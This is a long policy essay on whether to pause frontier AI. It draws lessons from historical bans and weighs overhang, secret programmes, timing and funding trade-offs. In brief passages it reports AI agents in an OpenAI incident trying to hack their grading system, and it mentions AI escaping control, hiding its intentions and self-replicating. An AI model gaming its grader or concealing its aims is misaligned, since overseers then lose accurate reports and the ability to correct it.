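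Berg and a small group met in April 1974. In a letter published that July, they asked researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as experiments involving animal tumour viruses and experiments making bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Agreement had taken about a year. Many scientists protested, nobody inspected the laboratories, and any laboratory with the right skills could have carried on. Yet everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

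The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided, though not unanimously, to resume the work under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. The most dangerous experiments required airlocks and exit showers, and some required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for the vast majority of this research, so it could punish a careless laboratory by withholding money. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal.

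The Asilomar moratorium on gene-splicing experiments is the best precedent for a short pause with a definite task. But scientists gave up only some experiments for a few months, and little money was at stake. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes commercial hopes that already existed, but Genentech, the first company to build a big business on the technique, did not open until 1976. No single funder has the power over AI companies that the main funder of this research had over scientists.

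### The test ban, 1963

The Soviet Union first proposed a ban on nuclear tests in May 1955, and it signed one with the United States and Britain in August 1963. In between, the three countries stopped full-scale testing without a treaty for nearly three years, starting in late 1958. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in 1960. American military chiefs complained that the moratorium delayed new weapons, according to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within the month. In 1962 the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests (Kimball and Boese 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*).

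The nuclear test ban talks kept failing over inspections, because an underground explosion can look like an earthquake. By early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept. That July, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, the negotiators avoided the problem by leaving underground tests legal, and they finished in ten days.

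The Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, which each side could detect with its own equipment. The United States and the Soviet Union had carried out more than 550 atmospheric tests together before they stopped. France continued until 1974 and China until 1980, since neither had signed. Some underground tests leaked radioactive material across borders, but the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) shows that the two superpowers tacitly agreed to keep their complaints quiet.

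The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Kennedy had promised the military chiefs an aggressive programme of underground tests to win their support, and these tests went on for three more decades. Kimball and Boese add that ending the most visible tests removed much of the public pressure for a complete ban. A cap on large training runs could likewise reassure the public while AI progress continued by other means.

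### Biological weapons, 1972

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive programme without waiting for anyone else, saying that such weapons could have uncontrollable consequences. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and stockpiling them, opened for signature in April 1972. Any country with a modern medical industry could have broken the ban, and the treaty provided no inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

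The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Around the time of the recombinant DNA moratorium, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that used genetic engineering, among other methods, to develop weapons. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the programme existed but learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

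The treaty still has no standing system of inspection. Daley cites research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that partly explains why: a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, and the factory around it may hold commercial secrets. Data centres have the same problem, though a large one is much harder to hide.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while Americans obey the rules. It cites Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet nuclear arms control. Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, would be a better example, since it shows that a superpower can break a treaty on a huge scale for many years. But the Soviet government largely kept the test ban, which the Americans could monitor. This suggests that inspections matter more than the character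 of the government that signs.

### CFCs, 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. The United States banned most spray cans containing them in 1978, but governments did not sign the Montreal Protocol until September 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The protocol at first required countries only to halve production by the end of the century, but later amendments turned this into an almost complete ban.

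The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members because a country with a chemical industry could otherwise have stayed out and sold CFCs to everyone else. A fund later helped poorer countries pay for the switch away from CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, began to support international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell the replacements.

Governments report their own production, but scientists can also measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one type had been rising for several years, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell back within about two years. Chinese factories had cheated, but they stopped once outsiders could prove it. One would not expect this from the National Institute for Public Policy's argument.

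PauseAI credits the Montreal Protocol with cutting emissions of ozone-destroying substances by more than 99%. That figure fits production better than emissions, because old refrigerators and foam still leak these substances. Even so, the protocol is the clearest success of the five, and it restricted a technology with real commercial value.

### Cloning and edited babies

After scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, many countries banned human cloning. Talks on a binding UN treaty began in 2001 but failed, mainly because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research, and the UN adopted a non-binding declaration in 2005 instead. PauseAI counts 60 countries with full or partial bans and reports no verified case of a cloned human. A fertility clinic or a rogue scientist could have tried it anyway, and in most countries the main checks were medical regulators and colleagues.

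Those checks failed for germline editing, which makes changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants can inherit. At a summit in 2015, scientists said it would be irresponsible to use this on babies until questions of safety and public consent were settled. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did it anyway and announced the birth of twin girls in November 2018. A court sentenced him to three years in prison the following year, and few scientists, if any, copied him in the next few years.

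A restraint can succeed even if one person breaks it, provided each breach does limited harm. AI Impacts' essay *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* warns that AI may be different. Two nuclear power plants produce about twice as much waste as one, but a single AI system might endanger everyone, so a ban that works as well as past ones may not work well enough.

### Which likenesses matter

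| | Producers | Commercial value | Military value | Visibility of a breach | Substitutes | Prior disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small field, mostly with one funder | Small then, large later | Uncertain | Low, until publication | Other experiments | None |
| Atmospheric tests | Four countries | None | High | High | Underground tests | Fallout, and the Cuban missile crisis |
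| Biological weapons | A few programmes, but many capable countries | None | Doubtful for nuclear powers | Very low | Nuclear weapons | Japan's wartime attacks, little known in 1972 |
| CFCs | A limited number of chemical companies | High | Very low | High, after a delay | New chemicals | The ozone hole |
| Cloning and germline editing | Many possible laboratories | Small | Very low | Low, until a birth | IVF and embryo screening | None |
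| Frontier AI | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Very high | High | High for large runs, low for small ones | Existing models, for some purposes | Break-ins in 2026, but no catastrophe |

The column on substitutes probably matters most. In each of the five cases, people who stopped could still get much of what they wanted another way. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cites another precedent, the protocol that banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely. That ban fits the pattern, because armies had many other weapons and could keep lasers for aiming. During an AI pause, existing models could still write software and answer customers, but a company or government that wants to be ahead of its rivals has no substitute for a better model.

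Earlier bans also suggest that countries are more likely to comply when others can monitor them. The superpowers largely kept a ban that they could monitor from a distance, while the Soviet Union broke one that nobody could monitor. Frontier AI falls between these cases because very large data centres are easier to monitor than small clusters. A treaty limited to those data centres would therefore have a better chance of holding than one that also covered small clusters.

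Having few producers helps less than campaigners hope. Only four countries had nuclear weapons when negotiators agreed on the test ban, and one of them, France, stayed out. Restraint can happen without a disaster, as it did when biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974. But the missile crisis and the ozone hole seem to have made governments agree sooner to treaties that others had already prepared. In September 1961, Kennedy and the British prime minister proposed banning only atmospheric tests, almost two years before the Soviet Union accepted the idea.

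None of the five cases required a government to give up something it thought might decide who dominates the world. The closest attempt was the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. A pause that kept China in second place could fail for the same reason as the Baruch Plan.

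### Is AI harder than Cold War arms control?

Anthropic warned in June that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos. Goldstein (2026) says in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the company still understates the difficulty, partly because its report never mentions China. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

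One strong reason to agree with them is that restraints can take a long time to develop. The test ban took eight years, and Daley notes that scientists spent two decades developing ways to monitor a complete ban. The other is that some Cold War treaties rested on a balance in which neither side could win. If a lead in AI could become a permanent monopoly, the leader would have less reason to accept limits or even to reveal what it is doing.

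AI is easier to restrain than the hydrogen bomb in one respect, because AI could escape and act on its own. Governments that feared this enough would hold back without any agreement, just as, in Katja Grace's example from the AI Impacts essay on slowing down AI, the whole world avoids eating sand without a treaty.

Earlier treaties also give little guidance on how to end a pause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed agreements including the Biological Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol and several nuclear treaties, and found none that set conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mostly say how a dissatisfied member may leave. That makes sense for a ban on biological weapons, which nobody hopes to lift, but most supporters of an AI pause expect development to resume one day. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation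 works out the conditions for relaxing the limits, and four months' notice for any country that wants to leave early. The recombinant DNA moratorium is a better model for ending a pause than any of the treaties, because the letter that started it also called for the conference that would decide what came next.

### Why the cases give no base rate

Grace uses a longer list of cases to argue that economic forces are weaker than people think. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. These examples are good evidence against the claim that a valuable technology is unstoppable, but they are weaker evidence about AI because nobody is neglecting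 it.

AI Impacts also studied geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. Restraint in these cases cost society up to trillions of dollars, but it is unclear how much of that money any company could have earned. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that anyone resisted a strong temptation. AI companies, by contrast, clearly expect to earn a great deal.

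A list like this also cannot show how often restraint works. If people had seriously tried to stop 100 technologies and succeeded with 20, a campaigner could accurately list eight successes and a sceptic eight failures, but neither list would show the 20% success rate. PauseAI lists only agreements that it regards as successes, and it includes the Biological Weapons Convention without mentioning the Soviet programme. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* deliberately collects cases of restraint to learn when it can happen. This is a sensible way to find possible causes, but researchers would need to check whether the same causes were present in the failures before relying on those causes.

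Some cases never reach either list, since historians may never hear of a dangerous idea that researchers quietly dropped. A ban that is being secretly violated can look like a success, and in 1978 the ban on biological weapons could easily have been counted as one. Even with all the facts, people can disagree about how to count the nuclear test ban, because it stopped most of the fallout but did little to stop the arms race.

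A fairer estimate would list every serious proposal to restrain a technology before looking at which ones succeeded. For weapons, the list could begin with the Hague conference of 1899, where governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years and not to fire shells designed to spread poison gas. Several major powers refused to renew the balloon ban in 1907, and both sides used gas in the First World War. Even a complete list would contain few technologies that companies and armies both wanted as much as they want AI, so its success rate would be a rough guide at best.

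## How a partial or badly timed pause could do harm

Campaigners might get a different kind of pause from the one they ask for. A government could halt AI development only at its own companies, exempt its armed forces, or lift the pause too suddenly. Stein-Perlman worried in 2023 that a partly successful campaign might do harm by leading to results like these.

Nora Belrose, who led EleutherAI's research into the inner workings of neural networks, made the fullest case that a partial pause could do harm in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). Belrose argued that, unlike an ideal pause, the one existing governments would probably adopt would leave out important countries and restrict software but not hardware. Belrose expected such a pause to make safety research worse, cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended, and push AI work underground or into countries with looser rules.

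David Manheim, who had proposed a moratorium based on an international agreement, replied that few people advocated the unilateral pause Belrose attacked. In remarks that Scott Alexander reprinted in *Pause For Thought*, Manheim said many opponents "were opposed to something different than what supporters were interested in suggesting". Alexander made the same complaint in 2026 in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a pause that binds both America and China, and an opponent keeps explaining why America must not pause alone.

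Manheim was right that most supporters wanted a treaty, but Belrose was predicting that their campaigning would lead to a unilateral pause, as it would if it produced only an American law. Some people now advocate a unilateral pause, at least as a first step. The AI Futures Project, for example, wants the United States to stop before China agrees to anything.

### Careful companies fall behind

Alexander points out that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a poorly enforced pause mainly holds those companies back. Belrose expected the least cautious researchers to join laboratories in countries without a pause, perhaps working remotely, while those countries' governments tried to attract investment and leap ahead.

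The usual reply is that a leader can pause for as long as its lead lasts without falling behind. Alexander jokes that if the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the West should pause for 1.9999 years. But nobody can measure a lead that precisely. If a country thinks it is six months ahead but is really four months ahead, a five-month pause leaves it a month behind.

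Stein-Perlman described a worse outcome in an email to Alexander. The United States might notice that China was catching up and end its pause early. American companies would then rush to use everything they had saved up, with most of their lead gone.

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training in 2026, and no rival has announced that it joined them. That fits Alexander's prediction, but the stops were too short to show whether a less careful company gained anything. The objection also matters less to people who think nobody could control a superhuman AI, since they would not feel much safer with a careful company in the lead.

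### Work moves into secret programmes

Governments would still want better AI under a ban on commercial training. If the ban exempted national security, the same engineers could continue in a military programme, without outside evaluators and probably with more interest in weapons. Belrose also feared that illegal private laboratories would rent chips in countries outside the pause. One commenter on the essay predicted that governments would comply only on paper, with the United States never auditing its secret laboratories and China never checking anything.

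The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows that a government can secretly continue banned work on a large scale, though the treaty it broke had no inspectors. A secret AI programme would have trouble recruiting and could not pay for its chips by selling to customers. It might therefore move more slowly than today's companies, but because nobody outside could inspect it, it could still be more dangerous than a faster project that outsiders watch. Governments may start such programmes even without a pause, so a pause would be responsible only for the additional ones.

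A third commenter noticed that some of Belrose's predictions conflict. Belrose expected governments to leave hardware alone because regulating it is politically difficult, but also expected them to be tempted to go to war over foreign data centres. A government willing to fight over AI would surely regulate chips first, and would pressure any small country that offered to host forbidden work. Each of these harms is possible, but adding them together exaggerates the likely damage.

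### The jump when a halt ends

Suppose the computing power available for one training run triples every year, and a government bans larger runs for two years while factories keep making chips. When the ban ends, a company can immediately do a run nine times (3 × 3) as large as its last one. This unused capacity is called an overhang. For comparison, OpenAI used roughly 65 times as much computing power for GPT-4 as for GPT-3.

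A temporary ban on training larger models could do harm if, when it ended, companies jumped straight to the size they would have reached without it. The harm would come from skipping the models in between, which would have given researchers a chance to find problems while they were still small.

Belrose used a slower growth rate, based on the computing power a fixed sum of money buys, which doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(2/2.5), or about 1.7, over a two-year halt. The tripling in the first example also requires companies to spend more each year, which investors might not finance during a halt. Limits on chip production would reduce the jump further.

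| During the two-year halt | First run afterwards, if the last was 1 |
|---|---|
| Available computing power triples yearly | 9 |
| Budgets stay flat and chips improve at Belrose's rate | 1.7 |
| A production limit holds growth to 20% a year | 1.4 |
| Factories make no new AI chips | 1 at most |

A gradual restart also helps, but the growing supply of chips prolongs it. If available computing power triples every year and the government lets the largest permitted run triple every six months, companies need two years to use up the ninefold backlog. If the limit only doubles every year, it never catches up, and the restart slows development permanently. Belrose doubted that politicians would follow a careful schedule.

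Better methods can add to the jump. Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly gain, which over two years would make each operation 36 times as effective. Combined with nine times the computing power, the first run would be equivalent to one 324 times larger. The 20% production limit would reduce that to about 52 times, so limiting chips alone would leave much of the problem. Both figures assume that companies use none of their new methods until the halt ends. If the rule lets them train smaller models during the halt, they can use the methods immediately, and much of the improvement arrives gradually.

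One reply in 2023 was to set the limit high enough to slow only the last stretch before dangerous AI. A commenter suggested starting at about 10^26 operations and doubling the limit every year. That limit would now be 8 × 10^26, which would not have stopped most of the Claude models released in 2026, because they took less than 10^26. Other supporters replied that a pause should last until AI is safe, by which time a jump would do less harm, but this works only if the pause lasts that long.

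Belrose's belief that AI would advance gradually if left alone is the premise that has changed most. Belrose quoted Altman, who wanted to solve the safety problem by "iterating our way through it". By July 2026, Axios reported, Altman was saying on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. If they are right, governments have to compare a possible jump after a halt with a possible jump without one. Belrose's argument for small steps then supports slowing down, provided the slowdown does not end in a jump.

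### Safety researchers lose access to stronger models

Belrose thought that safety researchers needed to test their ideas on increasingly capable models, and that a pause would limit them to GPT-4 or weaker models. Belrose called the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 a kind of natural pause. Researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they worked mostly on theory, and Belrose thought much of it was misleading. One sympathetic commenter would have traded ten years of pre-2018 research for one year of current research.

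Others answered that very few people worked on AI safety in those years, and that those who did didn't know what kind of AI would eventually be built. Researchers in 2023 knew much more and still had plenty to do. One commenter thought GPT-4 alone could supply material for hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of work. The handful of safety researchers Alexander asked also said GPT-4 was keeping them busy. Belrose clarified that a pause would not send everyone back to pure theory, but still said the research would get considerably worse.

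A pause today would leave researchers with far better models to study than a pause in 2023 would have. Amodei compares studying the models of 2023 to learning about human psychology from bacteria, but calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". A pause would still deny researchers the chance to study better models. It would also deny them those models' help, which would hardly have mattered in 2023 but matters more now that AI does a growing share of research, probably including safety research.

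Belrose also believed that safety research was going well, so a pause would achieve less. According to Belrose, the standard training method is almost impossible to trick, and it would remove an AI's secret plots because they do not help it earn better feedback. But cheating sometimes does help. In the July incident at OpenAI, as Amodei describes it, the agents tried to hack into the system that graded them. If such an attack succeeded during training, it could raise the model's score, and training would then encourage more attacks. One of Belrose's critics predicted in 2023 that reinforcement learning would become much more central and change the safety problem. Reinforcement learning has since become more central.

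### A temporary halt becomes permanent

In *The Possibility of an Indefinite AI Pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. A government could write an indefinite ban into law, or it could keep extending a short one. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. Regulators could also make the rules so strict that hardly anyone could comply. Barnett thinks this happened to American nuclear power, which has barely grown since 1990.

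Barnett gives two reasons to expect extensions. First, nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, particularly one that might hide its intentions. Second, the overhang grows as the pause continues, which makes politicians more afraid to end it. Many campaigners want a pause without an end date, so they would object to an extension only if AI had already become safe.

A long pause would also become harder to enforce over time. Barnett used an estimate that 10^24 operations, also the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, might eventually be enough to train an AI as capable as a human. That much computing cost about $1 million in 2023. If the price halves every two to three years, it will fall to about $30,000 to $100,000 within ten years, even without better methods. At some point, governments would have to monitor an enormous number of people. Barnett concludes that a pause lasting more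 than a few decades would probably require a global police state, and Belrose would oppose even a successful global pause because of this danger.

Alexander thinks it is silly to worry that a pause would lead to a world dictatorship, because treaties usually fail by not getting signed or not working, and because voters who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it threatened their laptops. Manheim similarly argues that most treaties do some good and that none so far has led to global tyranny. But Alexander takes seriously the risk of a very long pause, noting that California has come close to banning new houses without a police state. Barnett replies that a housing ban in California still works if people build in Switzerland, whereas a ban on AI cannot allow such exceptions.

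A government could delay the enforcement problem by also restricting chip improvements and research into better methods, but it would then have to police researchers, which is oppressive in a different way. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that any way of slowing AI gives some group power over its direction, and sees this as a reason to design the arrangement carefully. In 2026, at least, companies have ended their halts within weeks and Congress has passed no limits on training. A pause that collapses too early looks like the more immediate danger, though a frightening accident could change that quickly.

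### When to stop

If researchers learn more from stronger models, a pause should come as late as is safe. Alexander calls this a "surgical pause" and credits some of the strategy to an anonymous researcher at a major AI company, who proposed a conditional pause. For example, developers would have to stop once a model could do 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and survive without human help, at least 80% of the time. They could continue only after showing that they had dealt with the danger.

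The researcher thought a conditional pause would attract wider support than an immediate one, because most people agree that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and no company would have to give up anything it was already doing. Evidence of danger should also make governments willing to stop for longer. An immediate halt is easier to explain to the public, which the researcher considered a big advantage, and it may also be safer if nobody can recognise signs of danger in time. But if nothing bad happens after an early halt, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to stop again.

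Amodei reasons similarly about 2023, but he thinks the useful time to slow down has now arrived. The case for waiting for better models can always justify waiting a little longer, though. In 2028, somebody could say that the models of 2026 were too primitive to study. Choosing a date requires weighing what researchers would learn by waiting against the chance that waiting makes a halt impossible.

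Suppose a six-month pause now would produce 6 units of useful research, and the same pause two years from now would produce 18. If campaigners have an 80% chance of arranging the early pause and a 20% chance of arranging the later one, the early pause is worth 4.8 units on average and the later one 3.6. The later pause is better only if it is more than a third as likely as the early one.

In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that once smarter-than-human AI existed, people would have very little time to learn how to make it safe before the technology spread. He therefore wanted a long pause soon or, if that was impossible, at least quick progress on the equivalent of a sprinkler system.

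The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) cites the Project's own research to dispute the claim that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful AI. Someone who accepts this argument has little reason to support a pause at any date.

For people who do see a danger, the letter on pacing offers a compromise of preparing immediately and slowing down only "if it ever becomes necessary" (Fortune, 2026). Preparation avoids most of the harms described above, because no company loses ground and no overhang builds up.

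But preparing for a conditional pause takes time, and so does agreeing on the danger sign that would trigger it. If inspectors needed eighteen months to prepare, as under SB 27, a conditional pause agreed today could not rely on them until mid-2028, about a year after Kokotajlo's median date for AI that fully automates AI research. Someone other than the AI companies should decide when the condition has been met, because Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause and OpenAI began rewriting its own.

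## What pause work costs in other work not done

A successful pause would delay the benefits of more capable AI, such as cures for diseases. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes about this in a personal capacity, weighs that delay against the risk from AI. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and Carlsmith estimates the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. Carlsmith expects the first few years of a pause to achieve that easily. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts only people alive today, assumes a higher yearly risk of death, 2.5%, and concludes that a delay of more than a few years is usually too long.

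People who work for a pause give up other work, which goes undone even if no pause ever happens. Their donors could have paid for safety research, and their staff could have tested models or drafted a reporting law. Campaigners also use up some of the time officials have for AI, and they risk the credibility of everyone else who warns about AI.

### Money and people

Since 2023, PauseAI has campaigned in more than 15 countries on less than $600,000, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Fournes, its chief executive, expected the money to run out in October 2026. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that $300,000 a year would keep the group running, about $1 million would let it grow as planned, and $3.5 million would also pay for its first advertising. The UK branch had no money beyond June, according to *One year of PauseAI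 UK*. PauseAI US, a separate organisation, planned to spend about $260,000 on salaries in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's page *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a $200,000 grant to it.

MIRI is larger, and its accounts are a rare record of an organisation changing its priorities. MIRI's *Financial Statements* show that its spending on research fell from $3.2 million in 2024 to $1.8 million in 2025, while its spending on outreach rose from $1.8 million to $3.8 million. It spent $350,000 on advertising in 2025, up from $250 the year before. We can't judge from the accounts whether the research it gave up would have been any good.

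Some of the same people fund both pause work and other AI safety work. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports a $10 million gift from Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main funders of Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety. The gift is larger than the $8 million budget that MIRI (2025) projected for 2026. The Future of Life Institute depends even more heavily on a single donor, which accounted for 99% of its income in 2025, according to its *Financial Statements*.

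Technical safety groups have much more money. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of donors, reports that in 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical safety, security and building up the field. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports that FAR.AI, a research group, is using its new money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30.

| Organisation | Main work | Money |
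|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Grassroots campaign for a pause | Under $0.6 million in about three years |
| MIRI | Research and outreach, mostly about a halt | $7.7 million spent in 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | Campaigns and grants on several subjects | $46.2 million spent in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants |
| FAR.AI | Technical safety research | Over $30 million from several funders |
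| Redwood Research | Technical safety research | Over $70 million for two years, from Coefficient Giving |

The donors in Manifund's digest expect to give roughly $1.85 billion in 2026, though some of these figures are guesses and some money is counted twice. The $1 million PauseAI wants is about 0.05% of that. At this scale, pause campaigns can hardly be taking much money from safety research. They would compete with it more for funding if they grew as much as some of them hope to.

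Skilled people may be harder to replace than money, and what they give up to do pause work depends on what else they could do. An engineer who could design tamper-proof chips gives up a lot by handing out leaflets. In a comment on da Rui and Fournes's post, a founding director of PauseAI Australia describes being a maths teacher with "no technical skills and no capital" who began emailing politicians in early 2025. Safety research probably isn't the best alternative to campaigning for someone in that position. Other policy organisations train people for work that teachers can't easily do. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* records 74 participants in its three-month fellowships.

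Safety advocates can meet some politicians much more easily than others. ControlAI, a group that lobbies for an international ban on superintelligence, had 9 to 15 full-time staff in 2025 and early 2026. About three of them worked on the British parliament, where they held more than 160 meetings. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* also counts at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and industry, and about one with ControlAI. A minister who gives safety advocates one meeting may not give them another, so asking for a ban could use up the chance to ask for anything else. This matters less with backbenchers, since most of those ControlAI met had never heard anyone explain the risk of extinction from AI.

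### The break-even rule

Suppose a donor has $1 million to spend on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. Pause work is the better choice if:

added chance of a pause × risk that a pause removes > risk that the same money removes elsewhere

Suppose a pause would cut the risk by 5 percentage points, for instance from 20% to 15%, and $1 million of safety research would cut it by 0.005 points. To match that, $1 million of pause work has to raise the chance of a pause by 0.005 ÷ 5 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. An increase from 2% to 2.1% is worth the same as one from 40% to 40.1%.

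The answer depends almost entirely on these numbers, and none of them comes from data. The table shows how many percentage points $1 million would have to add to the chance of a pause.

| Risk that a pause removes | Money removes 0.0005 points elsewhere | 0.005 points | 0.05 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 5 points | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 point | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |

The hardest case in the table requires a thousand times as much as the easiest, and nobody has measured either input well enough to rule out many of the cases. Two donors who agree about how politics works could still give to different groups because one expects more from safety research.

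The rule must also account for campaigns that partly succeed. Suppose the $1 million also adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a botched pause, one that leaves out important countries and raises the risk by 2 points. Pause work then has to add 0.14 points to the chance of a good pause instead of 0.1. If the money added 0.5 points to the chance of a botched pause, the figure would be 0.3.

### What the published estimates are worth

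ControlAI's leaders Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, estimate the chance of a ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million. The smaller budget would pay for about 18 people to brief Congress, $16 million of advertising, and campaigns in the other G7 countries.

If $50 million bought the whole 10% chance of a ban within a year, each million would add 0.2 percentage points, twice what the donor in the example needs. If the campaign took three years at the same annual budget, each million would add only 0.07 points, which is too little. Another $450 million would add another 20 points, or only 0.04 per million, even if one year were enough. So a donor who believed every number here might contribute to the first $50 million but not to the rest. These calculations favor the campaign because they assume a ban would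 have no chance without the money.

Miotti and colleagues write that the probabilities come "mostly" from gut feeling, and list six barriers they considered:

- ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing very fast.
- Its lower estimates of what money can buy, such as advertising views per dollar, hold up.
- The approach works at this scale, and donors keep paying if it takes more than a year.
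- The issue becomes one of the ten most prominent in the United States and two or three other major countries.
- Governments act on a correct understanding of the danger and don't get distracted.
- The United States and China join a ban, or the countries that do join can deter the rest.

If these six were independent, each would need about a 68% chance of happening for all six to have a 10% chance. They probably aren't independent, since a frightened public would help with several at once. But 68% seems high for the last one, given how the two governments have behaved so far. On LessWrong, where the estimate appeared as *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, one reader asked why the larger figure was 30% and not 3% or 0.003%. Another replied that people on that forum state gut-level probabilities all the time. They do, but usually not to support a request for $50 million a year.

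lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns. By May 2026, ControlAI had persuaded 125 parliamentarians to sign its statement in 16 months, or about 94 a year. Zero Hour, a small climate campaign that also asks parliamentarians for public support but relies on pressure from their constituents, averaged about 45 a year. lgonza and the co-author conclude that funding ControlAI's outreach is probably among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. They disclose that they belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found.

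The numbers are impressive for three people, but the signatories endorsed "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", and the statement doesn't mention a pause or a ban. A parliamentarian could sign it and then vote for nothing stronger than compulsory testing. Judging cost-effectiveness from signatures requires an estimate of how much each one adds to the chance of a pause, and lgonza's comparison doesn't include that estimate.

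A more modest argument for pause work is that few people are doing anything like it. Dickens, in *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps*, reviewed 34 areas of work and 77 organisations for the research group Rethink Priorities, and found that policy advocacy and communication get too little attention. This neglect counts in favour of pause work, because each of the first few campaigners in a country can usually do more than the hundredth. But people also neglect work that is very hard, so neglect alone doesn't settle the matter.

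### How much effort should go to a halt

Carlsmith supports "significant effort" on restraining AI but opposes giving up technical safety work to concentrate on it. Technical work could make the difference in many plausible futures, including those without a pause. Carlsmith also expects even a good international agreement to last only a few years, perhaps somewhat longer, because governments would struggle to stop each other's research into better methods. If so, researchers would need to use those years to learn how to make AI safe.

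Pause work and safety research depend on each other. In a simple model, the value of a pause is the chance of getting one multiplied by the safety research done during it, and each is proportional to its share of effort. An even split gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while putting 90% into either gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The real relationship is surely messier, and safety research is also useful without a pause, which favours giving it more than half. But funding is now so heavily weighted towards research that there might be room for more pause work even after this correction.

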